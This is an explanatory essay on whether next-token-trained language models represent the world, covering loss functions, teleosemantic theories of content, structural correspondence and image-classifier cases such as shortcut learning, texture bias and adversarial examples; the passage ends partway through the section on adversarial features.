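# Can a model trained to predict next tokens be said to model reality, and does its designed purpose matter?

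## What does a next-token predictor do, and what could "modelling reality" mean?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next piece of a passage that somebody wrote, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the real continuation more probable. This is repeated an enormous number of times.

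People write about chemistry, wars and the way to the station, so a network that continues their writing well often produces true statements about those things. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a system that learns only from text can model only text, while others think it comes to model some of what the text describes. They also disagree about whether it matters that the network's original training scores only how well it predicts text.

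### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which splits into "un", "believ" and "able". The full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed before training starts. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives its typical size as around 100,000 tokens.

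Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example using the words "So long and thanks for" and a pretend vocabulary of four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The network's only output is a list like this, called a probability distribution, whose values add up to one.

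To produce a sentence, the surrounding software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same opening can lead to different sentences. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with the samples people see. For example, a model that assigns "Rome" a 1% probability as the location of the Eiffel Tower will occasionally write that the tower is in Rome, but that sentence is poor evidence of what the model has learned about the tower.

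### What the loss measures

The first stage of training, pretraining, runs next-token prediction over a vast body of text, most of it from the web. At each position the network outputs its distribution, and the training program looks up the token that actually comes next. The penalty, called the loss, is

loss = −log p(actual next token)

with the natural logarithm. A token that the model gave a probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The probabilities of individual wrong tokens do not appear in the formula. After averaging the loss over a batch of text, the program works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower that average, and moves each a little. Nobody has to label anything, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, because the next word of the text is itself the answer key.

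Suppose the text so far is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Rome" a probability of 0.01. If the next word is "Paris", the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. If the passage is a joke and the next word is "Rome", the loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, more than forty times as large, and training adjusts the model to make "Rome" more likely. This happens even though the model was right about the tower, because the loss compares the model's output only with the text.

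The same holds for averages. Take a hundred passages that match word for word up to "The Eiffel Tower is in", of which 98 continue with "Paris" and two with "Rome". A model that gives the two cities 0.98 and 0.02 has an average loss of 0.098. One that gives "Paris" 0.999 and "Rome" 0.001, which is closer to what a well-informed person would think about the tower, has an average loss of 0.139. The lowest average goes to the model whose probabilities match the proportions in the text, jokes and errors included. (Real passages seldom match word for word, and a model can often pick up from earlier sentences that a joke is coming.)

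The *Lecture Notes* state that a model should predict "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is". This could be because Berlin is the capital or because text usually continues that way. Pretraining enforces the match with the text, which agrees with the facts most of the time, and Jurafsky and Martin list sentences that show how much a network could learn as a result. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes some literary history. Their last example is "The professor said that he". After enough sentences like it, a network may come to associate professors only with men, a stereotype that lowers the loss in the same way as the arithmetic does.

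### A model of text?

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes language models as "generative mathematical models of the statistical distribution of tokens" in the public body of human writing. On his account, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in that body of writing, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. "The Shire" is a good answer about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, and so is "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle". Next-token prediction treats these answers alike, although a human reader would see that the first is about a physical event, the second is about an event in a novel, and the third only completes the wording of a rhyme.

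This is hard to fault as a description of a pretrained model's inputs, outputs and scoring. But Shanahan (2022) went further, writing that the internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether the predicted words are true. The description of the task does not establish that claim about the inside of the network. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the general mistake of inferring, from the fact that pretraining minimises prediction error, that a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot do anything more sophisticated. The inference fails because the learning objective shaped the model but does not fully describe what training produced.

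Scott Alexander makes the same point with an analogy to evolution in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten). Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why anyone who wants to know what LLMs *really* do should stop at tokens, when the underlying operations are only linear algebra. If calling an LLM "just a number cruncher" leaves out too much, calling it "just a next-token predictor" may too.

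Shanahan later wrote, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), that he never meant to endorse the stronger view that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor. He says he was concerned with when words like "belief" are appropriate. The objections remove a quick argument that a language model cannot model the world, but they are not evidence that it does. Experiments are needed to check Alexander's guess that the inside of such a system "probably looks like a world-model".

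After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of instructions with good responses, on human judgements of which of two responses is better, and on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lin stresses that this changes the same weights that pretraining set, rather than just adding a filter. The assistants of 2026 have been fine-tuned extensively, so "trained to predict next tokens" describes only part of their training, and philosophers dispute how far the rest changes what the models are for.

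### Four senses of "models reality"

The name "language model" does not establish that a system models reality. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) remark in a footnote to *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the term can mislead, since these are engineered systems with practical uses and often not scientific models built to represent or explain a phenomenon. Engineers also call a spam filter a model. The word "representation" can mislead too, because according to Millière and Buckner, machine learning practitioners apply it loosely to any internal pattern that correlates with some feature of the input. The claim that a language model models reality could mean at least four things.

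In the weakest sense, a system models reality if it carries information about the world, meaning that its states and the world's are statistically related, so observing one changes the probabilities of the other. If the Eiffel Tower had been built in Lyon, guidebooks would place it there, and a model trained on them would give "Lyon" a high probability. The tower's location is not part of the loss, but it affects what people write and therefore affects the weights.

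A stronger claim is that the system's internal structure corresponds to the structure of the world. This requires a mapping that preserves relations, not just a link between one internal state and one fact. For example, the internal states for various cities might be arranged in a way that matches the distances between the cities on a map.

The claim may instead be that the system's function is to represent the world, meaning that this is what it is supposed to do. A function sets a standard of correctness, which the system can fail to meet. Philosophers disagree about whether functions come from a designer's intention, a history of selection, or something else.

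Finally, people may use the system to draw conclusions about the world, whatever is going on inside it and whatever its makers intended.

A dinner candle can track time without having the function of doing so. Its height carries information about how long it has been burning. The heights also correspond in structure to stretches of time, since the candle uses about as much wax in an hour late in the evening as in an hour at the start. But its function is to give light, so if a draught makes it burn twice as fast, this is not an error about the time. A guest can still use the candle to work out that dinner has lasted two hours.

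Now suppose that a manufacturer prints hour marks down the side of the candle and sells it as a candle clock. The wax and the flame behave as before, but the candle now has the function of showing the time, and in a draught it shows the wrong time. It has that function even when it is unlit in its box and its height carries no information about the hour. The marks on the unlit candle still run in the same order as the hours of the evening, so there is also a structural correspondence, though it is not being used. Millière and Buckner note that such correspondences are trivially common, so they also require that the system's success at its task depend on the correspondence. This is use by the system, which is different from people's use of the system. A guest who reads the hour off the unlit candle clock is also using it to draw a conclusion about the world, but the conclusion is worthless.

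For language models, two of the four claims are fairly easy to grant. People use the models to draw conclusions about the world. It is also hard to deny that the models carry information about the world, given how the training text came about; Millière and Buckner call the causal link between model and world indirect but arguably established. The disagreement is over structure and function. Researchers can look inside a network to investigate whether its internal states correspond to anything outside the text, and whether the network relies on that correspondence. It is harder to test by inspection whether the network has the function of representing the world, because two physically identical candles can differ in function.

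This report therefore asks whether a next-token predictor models reality and whether its purpose bears on the answer. How much purpose matters depends on what "modelling reality" means. If it requires only information about the world or structural correspondence to it, we can ignore what the builders wanted. The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) holds that a system's internal states are about the world only if they stand in the right informational relation to it and also have the function of carrying that information. On a view like this, we have to answer the second question before we can answer the first.

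## What separates something made to represent the world from something that merely carries information about it?

Most objects carry information about something, because their condition depends on what has happened to them. In a dry region, a tree grows faster in wet years and adds wider rings, so someone who saws it down can learn about the weather of past decades. A mercury thermometer carries information about the weather too, because mercury expands as it warms. But a thermometer, like the candle clock, can be wrong, whereas it would be odd to say that a tree ring gives the wrong rainfall.

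In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice described a similar contrast between two kinds of meaning. A doctor who says "those spots mean measles" cannot add that the patient doesn't have measles, because in that case the spots didn't mean measles. But a passenger who says that three rings on the bell mean the bus is full can add that it isn't full and that the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the spots' kind of meaning natural meaning, and tree rings have it too. A thermometer has both kinds. If an air bubble gets into the column, the mercury may stand at the 25-degree mark in a room that is at 20 degrees. To someone who knows about the bubble, that height is still a good natural sign of 20 degrees, but the number printed beside it is wrong.

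### How much information a tree ring carries

Another philosopher, Fred Dretske, analysed natural meaning with the help of Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which measures how far one event narrows down the possibilities for another. In an example from Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant job and send their employer a memo with the loser's name on it. Choosing one of eight equally likely people settles log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. How much of this reaches the employer depends on the reliability of the memo:

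information transmitted = information generated − equivocation

Equivocation is the average uncertainty about the draw that remains after reading the memo. If the memos are always accurate, equivocation is zero and the memo carries all 3 bits. If the messenger loses the memo and writes a name at random, equivocation is 3 bits and the new memo carries no information about the draw, even if the name happens to be right. In another version, the employees want to spare Barbara, so they write "Herman" whenever she is drawn. A memo naming Herman then leaves two equally likely candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty. A quarter of the memos name Herman, so equivocation is 0.25 bits and a memo carries 2.75 bits on average.

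The same formula works for tree rings. Suppose that half of all years are wet, and that a tree grows a wide ring in 80% of wet years and 20% of dry ones. A century then contains 40 wide rings from wet years and 10 from dry years, so a wide ring has a 0.8 probability of coming from a wet year. By the same reasoning a narrow ring has a 0.8 probability of coming from a dry year. Without the tree, guessing whether a given year was wet is like guessing a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. With the ring, the uncertainty that remains is

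−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

The ring therefore carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the rain.

Someone who has the weather records but not the tree can use them to guess how wide a ring was. The calculation is the same, so the rain carries 0.28 bits about the ring. The two amounts also match when wet years are less common. If only one year in five is wet, the ring lowers the uncertainty about the rain from 0.72 bits to 0.54, and the rain lowers the uncertainty about the ring from 0.90 to 0.72, a reduction of 0.18 bits both times. This quantity, called mutual information, is always symmetric. Carrying information about something is therefore not enough to be *about* it, because the rain of 1931 carries information about the tree but isn't about the tree.

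Dretske also had a stricter notion, on which a signal carries the information *that* something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) defines this as requiring that the thing really is the case, and that its probability given the signal is 1 while certain background conditions hold. By this standard a wide ring does not carry the information that the year was wet, because one wide ring in five comes from a dry year. In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes says this requirement is a mistake, and calls this his central objection to Dretske's theory, though not a fatal one. Few natural signs would meet the requirement, and those that do can stop meeting it when the background changes. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry gives Dretske's example of a doorbell that rings only when somebody is at the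 door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels begin to ring them, the sound no longer indicates a visitor.

Averages can also hide differences between signals. While the employees are protecting Barbara, a memo naming Nancy is completely reliable, although the memos carry only 2.75 bits on average. Dretske reports that philosophers disagree about whether an employer who trusts every memo can learn from this one that Nancy lost. He compares the memos to an instrument that is accurate below 100 and erratic above it, used by someone who would believe any reading.

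On both the strict and the statistical notion, information can exist without anyone to receive it. Dretske thinks there would be information in a world without life. Information also cannot be false. If beetles strip a tree's leaves in a wet year and it grows a narrow ring, a climatologist may wrongly conclude that the year was dry, but the error is in that inference, not in the ring.

### Why a map is about a territory

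Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't explain why a map of a valley is about the valley but the valley is not about the map. In *Teleosemantics!*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that the map is about the territory because someone or something optimised the map to fit the territory, and not the other way round. For example, if a flood carries off a bridge, a surveyor erases the bridge from her map. She could also restore the fit by rebuilding the bridge, but she would then be changing the territory rather than making a map.

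Demski allows that the full story may be complicated, and being the side that gets adjusted can't be quite enough to make something a representation. Builders adjust a house until it matches the architect's drawings, yet the house does not represent the drawings. One difference is that people use maps to learn about places, while a house isn't meant to help anyone learn what is in the drawings. Demski's definition of fit can accommodate this difference because it requires an intended way of decoding the map.

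He also argues that information could not settle what a map is about even if it were asymmetric, because probabilities depend on somebody's viewpoint. Dretske would have resisted this, since *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) describes information as "perfectly objective", although he later accepted that one could interpret the probabilities either way. The argument from symmetry is stronger because it holds on any interpretation.

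Demski adopts a view called teleosemantics, from the Greek words for purpose and sign. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Dretske developed it in the 1980s to explain how a physical state of the brain can be about something else.

### How selection makes error possible

The simple theory that a brain state represents whatever causes it fails because anything that might have counted as an error becomes part of what the state represents. Suppose that cats usually cause a certain state in Joan, and one evening a small fox causes it. We would naturally say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. But on this theory the fox is now one of the causes, so the state represents "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement whose parts are joined by "or").

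Teleosemantics deals with this by appealing to functions. Biologists say that a function of the pineal gland is to secrete the hormone melatonin. On the account most teleosemanticists accept, this means that such glands secreted melatonin in the past and natural selection favoured them for it. A damaged gland that secretes nothing still has the function, because damage does not change its ancestry. So what a thing does can differ from what it is supposed to do, even if nobody designed it.

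Dretske applied this to information. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, even on occasions when it indicates something else. If Joan's state has the function of indicating cats, it still represents a cat when a fox triggers it, so it misrepresents the scene. The function can come from evolution, but Papineau also appeals to learning, and Dretske to conditioning, in which rewards and punishments strengthen some of an animal's internal connections at the expense of others. The theory is therefore relevant to anything that gets its structure from training.

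Philosophers' most common example is a frog that darts out its tongue at small dark things moving past. On Millikan's theory, a representation is a message between a producer and a consumer that have come to work together. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the system that controls the tongue consumes it. Millikan takes the signal's content to be what had to be true in the past for the consumer to succeed at whatever caused natural selection to preserve it. The tongue fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal represents frog food at that place and time. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past the frog and it snaps, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as food.

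Karen Neander disagrees. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection favoured that response because such things were often nutritious. Selection cannot have favoured the system for responding to nutritional value, which it does not detect. On her theory, the signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving. The frog that snaps at the pellet has seen it correctly and is unlucky that it isn't food. Error is still possible, because a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

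### One history, several contents

The disagreement about the frog reflects the general difficulty that the same history of selection seems to support several descriptions of what a state is for. Dretske raised it himself with the example of sea bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean leads down into mud with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. If the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud, this looks like a natural case of error. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have done so accurately. Selection favoured both functions, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

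Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that its states could not represent a fixed list of nearby signs. That requirement would rule out error in any perceptual system that works from birth, and he later seems to have dropped it as a general condition. Neander instead relies on the order of means and ends. Selection favoured frogs that responded to a certain pattern of light because this was their means of responding to the moving speck, not the other way round, so the signal represents the speck.

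Millikan's theory has the opposite problem, because the contents it assigns are too specific. An infected fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy fly with a crow next to it. Critics therefore object that on her theory the signal should represent something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could only have the function of producing such a signal if it were sensitive to signs of infection and crows, and it isn't. The reply is sensible, but it gives the signal's producer, here the visual system, a bigger role in fixing content than many readers found in her original theory.

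A history of selection still creates a standard that a state can fail to meet, but history alone may not always settle which standard applies. For example, Millikan and Neander can agree on every fact about the frog's ancestors and still disagree about whether the frog is wrong about the pellet.

### Swampman

Another objection is that history should not matter at all. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses this "Swampman" to test theories of what fixes content. He would look at a cat, call it a cat and stroke it, and the events in his brain would match those in the brain of an ordinary person doing the same. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so if content depends on history, he is not thinking about the cat.

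Papineau replies, as Demski describes it in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, that teleosemantics is a scientific identification, like the claim that water is H₂O. An imaginary liquid that behaved like water without being H₂O would not refute chemistry, and an imaginary man does not refute a theory about actual minds. This is reasonable as long as the theory only has to cover animals. Animals with well-organised brains always have a history of selection too, so it makes little practical difference which of the two representation depends on. An unfamiliar kind of system may have one without the other.

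Nicholas Shea accepts part of the objection. Landau and Keren report that he holds that a newly formed Swampman has no settled contents but acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings, gets feedback, and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Demski suggests something similar, reasoning that a brain is itself an optimiser and would soon start making Swampman's thoughts fit the world better.

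Demski also considers dropping the appeal to history. He distinguishes historical optimisation, where some process actually shaped the thing, from structural optimisation, where the thing is merely well explained by the hypothesis that it serves a purpose. Swampman's thoughts are optimised in the structural sense. Demski thinks the same is true of a patch of gas whose particles happen to form the symbols "1+1=2" for an instant. Anyone who wants Swampman to have meaningful thoughts must either accept that the gas means something or find a relevant difference between the two. Demski treats this as a matter of choice, and warns that his discussion is too loose for firm conclusions.

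One commenter on the post suggests that Swampman differs from the gas because Swampman has working systems that produce signals and others that consume them, while the gas has neither. Another commenter points out that it has proved hard to explain in purely structural terms how something can be *supposed* to do what it fails to do. For example, if the lightning had copied a man with a damaged pineal gland, the original gland would count as damaged because of what such glands were selected for, but the copy would have no such history. Shea's reply avoids this problem because it keeps the connection between history and error. It implies that Swampman's first few thoughts are about nothing in particular, but that seems tolerable.

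### Structural correspondence

Some theories of representation start from structural correspondence, a mapping that preserves a pattern of relations, rather than from causes or selection. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the relations themselves can differ. On a thermometer, a taller column corresponds to a higher temperature, although being taller is a different relation from being hotter.

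Millière and Buckner call such correspondences trivially common. For example, any four pebbles of different weights can be paired with any four cities of different populations so that the heaviest pebble goes with the largest city, the next heaviest with the next largest, and so on. The order of the pebbles by weight then matches the order of the cities by size. The pebbles correspond just as well to four mountains in order of height, or four novels in order of length. If correspondence were enough for representation, the pebbles would represent all of these things at once, so saying that they represented the cities would tell us nothing. Richer structures, with many relations to preserve, make chance matches rarer, but they still leave many candidates for what is represented.

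Demski objects to the proposal that a structure represents whichever candidate it fits best. He gives the example of a blindfolded woman who is in Paris but believes she is in London. She may have a detailed picture of the streets around her, all of it wrong. A defender could answer that her many true beliefs about London and Paris tie the picture to the right places. Demski doubts that the best overall fit must always pick out the right places, and he dislikes the idea that the meaning of one small part of a map should depend on the accuracy of all the rest.

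Most defenders of structural correspondence therefore require, as Millière and Buckner do, that the system exploit it. Williams quotes a fuller statement of this condition by Lee and Calder. The system must undertake some task, such as finding its way to a place. The outcome must depend on a mechanism with a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is. This last requirement excludes the pebbles, since nothing anyone does with them on the beach would go worse if their weights were in a different order.

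Williams's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region containing place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular spot it knows. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong excitatory connections, so the pattern of connections preserves the pattern of distances between places. In several models of route planning, activity passes along these connections while the rat is not moving, and this process finds the shortest route to a goal. If such a model is right, a rat whose connections matched the distances poorly would tend to choose bad routes, and the match explains why a normal rat chooses good ones.

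Even then it may be unclear which correspondence the system exploits. Internal states that line up with one outside structure may also line up with another that resembles it, and only one of the two may explain the system's success. Williams thinks this is a serious problem for experiments that find maps and timelines inside language models.

The exploitation condition also relies on a notion of success, which requires a standard. A rock that rolls to the bottom of a hill has not succeeded at anything. Shea's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, takes its standard from the same sources as teleosemantics. The system must produce some outcome robustly, meaning from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilised that outcome, although Shea also allows functions that come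 from design. The mechanism that produces the outcome must use internal states that either carry information about the surroundings or correspond to them in structure. So on Shea's theory, correspondence is one way a system does its job, and the system's history or designer determines what that job is.

### What fixes the target of a model?

Scientific models and city maps, unlike the brain states of frogs and rats, have users who interpret them. Philosophers of science have asked separately what makes something a model of one thing rather than another. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant sorts their answers into three groups, according to whether they think a model's target is determined by its content, its users' intentions, or norms of use.

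According to content-views, a model must share relevant features or structure with its target. This explains why studying the model can teach us about the target, and how the equations for a simple pendulum can apply to every pendulum, including ones no physicist has thought of. But similarity has the same problem as mutual information, which is that it runs both ways. A pendulum is as similar to its model as the model is to the pendulum, so hardly anyone thinks similarity is sufficient for representation. On a more careful version, similarity makes something a *potential* representation, which becomes an actual one when a person or some causal mechanism picks out a relevant similarity.

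It is doubtful that similarity is even necessary for representation, because a bad model of something still represents it, just as a map with many mistakes is still a map of its city. The philosopher Mauricio Suárez made this objection to content-views.

Intention-based views allow for misrepresentation because they let users decide what a model represents. For Ronald Giere, users propose that a model is similar to some target, and they may be wrong. For Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, users interpret the model in terms of the target, as a map reader takes symbols to stand for metro stations. The model misrepresents the target if, on that interpretation, it leads to false conclusions about it.

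Ruyant objects that this gives users too much power. Suppose a tourist tries to find his way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon. If his intentions determined what the map represents, it would be a very inaccurate map of Brussels. It seems more natural to say that he is misusing a map of Lisbon, possibly an excellent one. Its many mismatches with the streets of Brussels would not be the cartographer's errors. Misrepresentation would occur if the map left out a street in Lisbon. The publisher could correct that omission in the next edition, but no correction to the map of Lisbon would help the tourist, who needs a different map.

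A defender of intentions might answer that the cartographer's intention is the one that counts. But an intention that binds everyone who later buys the map works much like a rule, and this is close to Ruyant's own position. On norm-views, such as Suárez's, a model's target depends on norms of appropriate use, which may come from its makers, from institutions or from settled practice. For example, the pair of equations called the Lotka–Volterra model represents populations of predators and prey because the scientific community accepts this as an appropriate use. Norm-views allow for misuse, since the tourist breaks the norms for his map. They also allow for misrepresentation, because a norm does not guarantee that the model is any good.

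Demski also ends up appealing to norms, to account for lies. Someone who says "the sun is green today" has not chosen the words to fit the facts, but the sentence still means that the sun is green. Demski explains this by saying that a whole community keeps words tied to their meanings, by discouraging lying and correcting people who say "wire" when they mean a hose.

Norm-views explain little about why a representation succeeds. Astrologers have settled rules for reading a birth chart, so on a norm-view the chart represents a person's prospects, but badly, which seems right. But the norms do not explain why the Lotka–Volterra model often works better than a birth chart. To explain that, one has to look at how the model's structure relates to its target, and whether the useful conclusions depend on that relation.

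### Does an incidental carrier represent anything?

None of these accounts makes a ring in a living tree a representation of rainfall, because the tree has no system that reads its rings and no tree has ever benefited from the information they carry about rain. The sequence of ring widths does match the sequence of wet and dry years fairly well, so on a content-view it could become a representation.

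The accounts differ when a climatologist drills a core from a tree and uses its rings to work out the rainfall of past centuries. On an intention-view, the rings now represent rainfall because she interprets them that way. On a norm-view, they do so once her profession has accepted methods for reading them. A teleosemanticist can agree in a sense, since people can give the rings a purpose, as they do with a hammer. But Millikan, Dretske and Neander were trying to explain how some states can be about things without anyone to interpret them, and the core doesn't help explain that. Much of the apparent disagreement between philosophers of science and philosophers of mind comes from asking different questions.

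A more stubborn disagreement concerns states that a system does use and that carry information about more than one thing. Paul Pietroski invented an example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Natural selection favours the mutation only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. A kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

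State B carries information about red things and, because of where the kimu go, about places free of their predators, the snorf. Millikan accepts that on her theory B represents the absence of snorf, since avoiding them is what made the behaviour useful. Carolyn Price agrees, because avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than liking red. On Neander's theory B represents red, because the kimu's visual system can detect red but not the absence of snorf. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the kimu know nothing about snorf, and suggests planting a red flag in the middle of a group of snorf. The kimu would walk eagerly towards it. On Millikan's theory they would be misrepresenting the place as free of snorf, while on Neander's they would be seeing the flag correctly.

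## How do image classifiers, weather models and other software approximations compare?

It takes an argument to establish what a frog's visual signal is for. This is usually easier with software, because somebody wrote the program for a reason and can say what it was. From that purpose we can tell what the program's output is about and when it is wrong, but not how often it will be wrong.

### A formula for the sine

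Many programs need the sine of an angle. For small angles, measured in radians, a programmer can use

sin x ≈ x − x³/6

At x = 0.5 the formula gives 0.4792. The true value is 0.4794, so the error is about 0.0003. At x = 3 the formula gives −1.5, while the sine of 3 is 0.14.

The second answer is a bad error only because the programmer wanted the sine. If the programmer had wanted the value of the cubic x − x³/6 itself, −1.5 would be exactly right.

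The programmer also knows where the formula fails. Its error is provably never larger than |x|⁵/120, which is below 0.001 for every x between −0.65 and 0.65. At x = 3 this bound is about 2, which is useless for a quantity between −1 and 1. Since sin 3 equals sin(π − 3), a careful programmer applies the formula to 0.1416 instead and gets 0.14112, which is correct to five decimal places. Programs that learn from examples seldom have such a bound.

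### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes a photograph and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "airliner". Its makers want it to name what is in the picture, but training compares its output with the label somebody attached, typically using the same kind of loss as next-token prediction. If that person labeled a husky as a wolf, training pushes the classifier to give "wolf" a higher probability for that picture.

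Shortcut learning is a bigger problem for image classifiers than wrong labels. Even when every label is right, a network can lower its loss by using anything in the picture that predicts the label, whether or not it is part of the animal. The best-known example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by detecting snow.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, though people often retell the story as an accident. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without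 snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment shows that shortcuts are possible and that trained people can miss them, but it can't show how common shortcuts are.

The same paper has a less contrived example. A classifier learned to separate online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right about 94.0% of the posts held back for testing. On web pages about the same two subjects it was right only 57.3% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Authors' names and header lines gave the answer away in both the training posts and the test posts. Removing many of these clues lowered the test score to 88.6% but raised the score on the web pages to 69.0%,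 so choosing the classifier with the higher test score would have meant choosing the one that did worse on the web pages.

#### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, looked for a shortcut that nobody had planted. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard networks for images, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network whose top answer for the cat was "Indian elephant".

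The training task may explain the difference. Two members of the team, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, had also built a network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Since a network can do this well without seeing whole shapes, the task does little to make networks learn them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 with the same design as before, trained on the repainted images, chose shape 81% of the time.

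Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the repainting spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Forcing a choice between two conflicting cues also shows only which cue determines a network's answer in that conflict, which doesn't establish which cue the network needs to classify an image.

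In their own experiment, they removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy, while people kept 98% of theirs. When they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys even the shapes of small parts, the network kept only 28% and people kept 76%. This suggests that the older network relied mainly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear.

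The same experiment suggests that newer networks are more robust. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled images. A version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, kept 76%, about the same as people. The test was fairly easy, since a ResNet-50 already classified most of the images with high confidence. Burgert and colleagues also warn that some modern training methods alter images in ways that resemble the test, which may have helped the newer networks.

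They found that networks trained on satellite images depend much more on texture, and those trained on medical images depend more on colour. Neither is obviously a fault. A ploughed field has a characteristic texture but no characteristic outline, so texture is a good cue for recognising it. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for and where people will use it.

#### Patterns that people cannot see

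A change to a photograph that is too small for people to notice can make a classifier label it differently. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Many treated these examples as malfunctions until *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that classifiers were responding to real patterns in the data.

In their framework, a feature *f* is any function that turns an image *x* into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y · f(x)* is above zero. It is *robustly* useful if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. "Has pointed ears" might be robustly useful, while a faint pattern of pixels might be useful but not robustly so. Standard training does not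 distinguish between the two.

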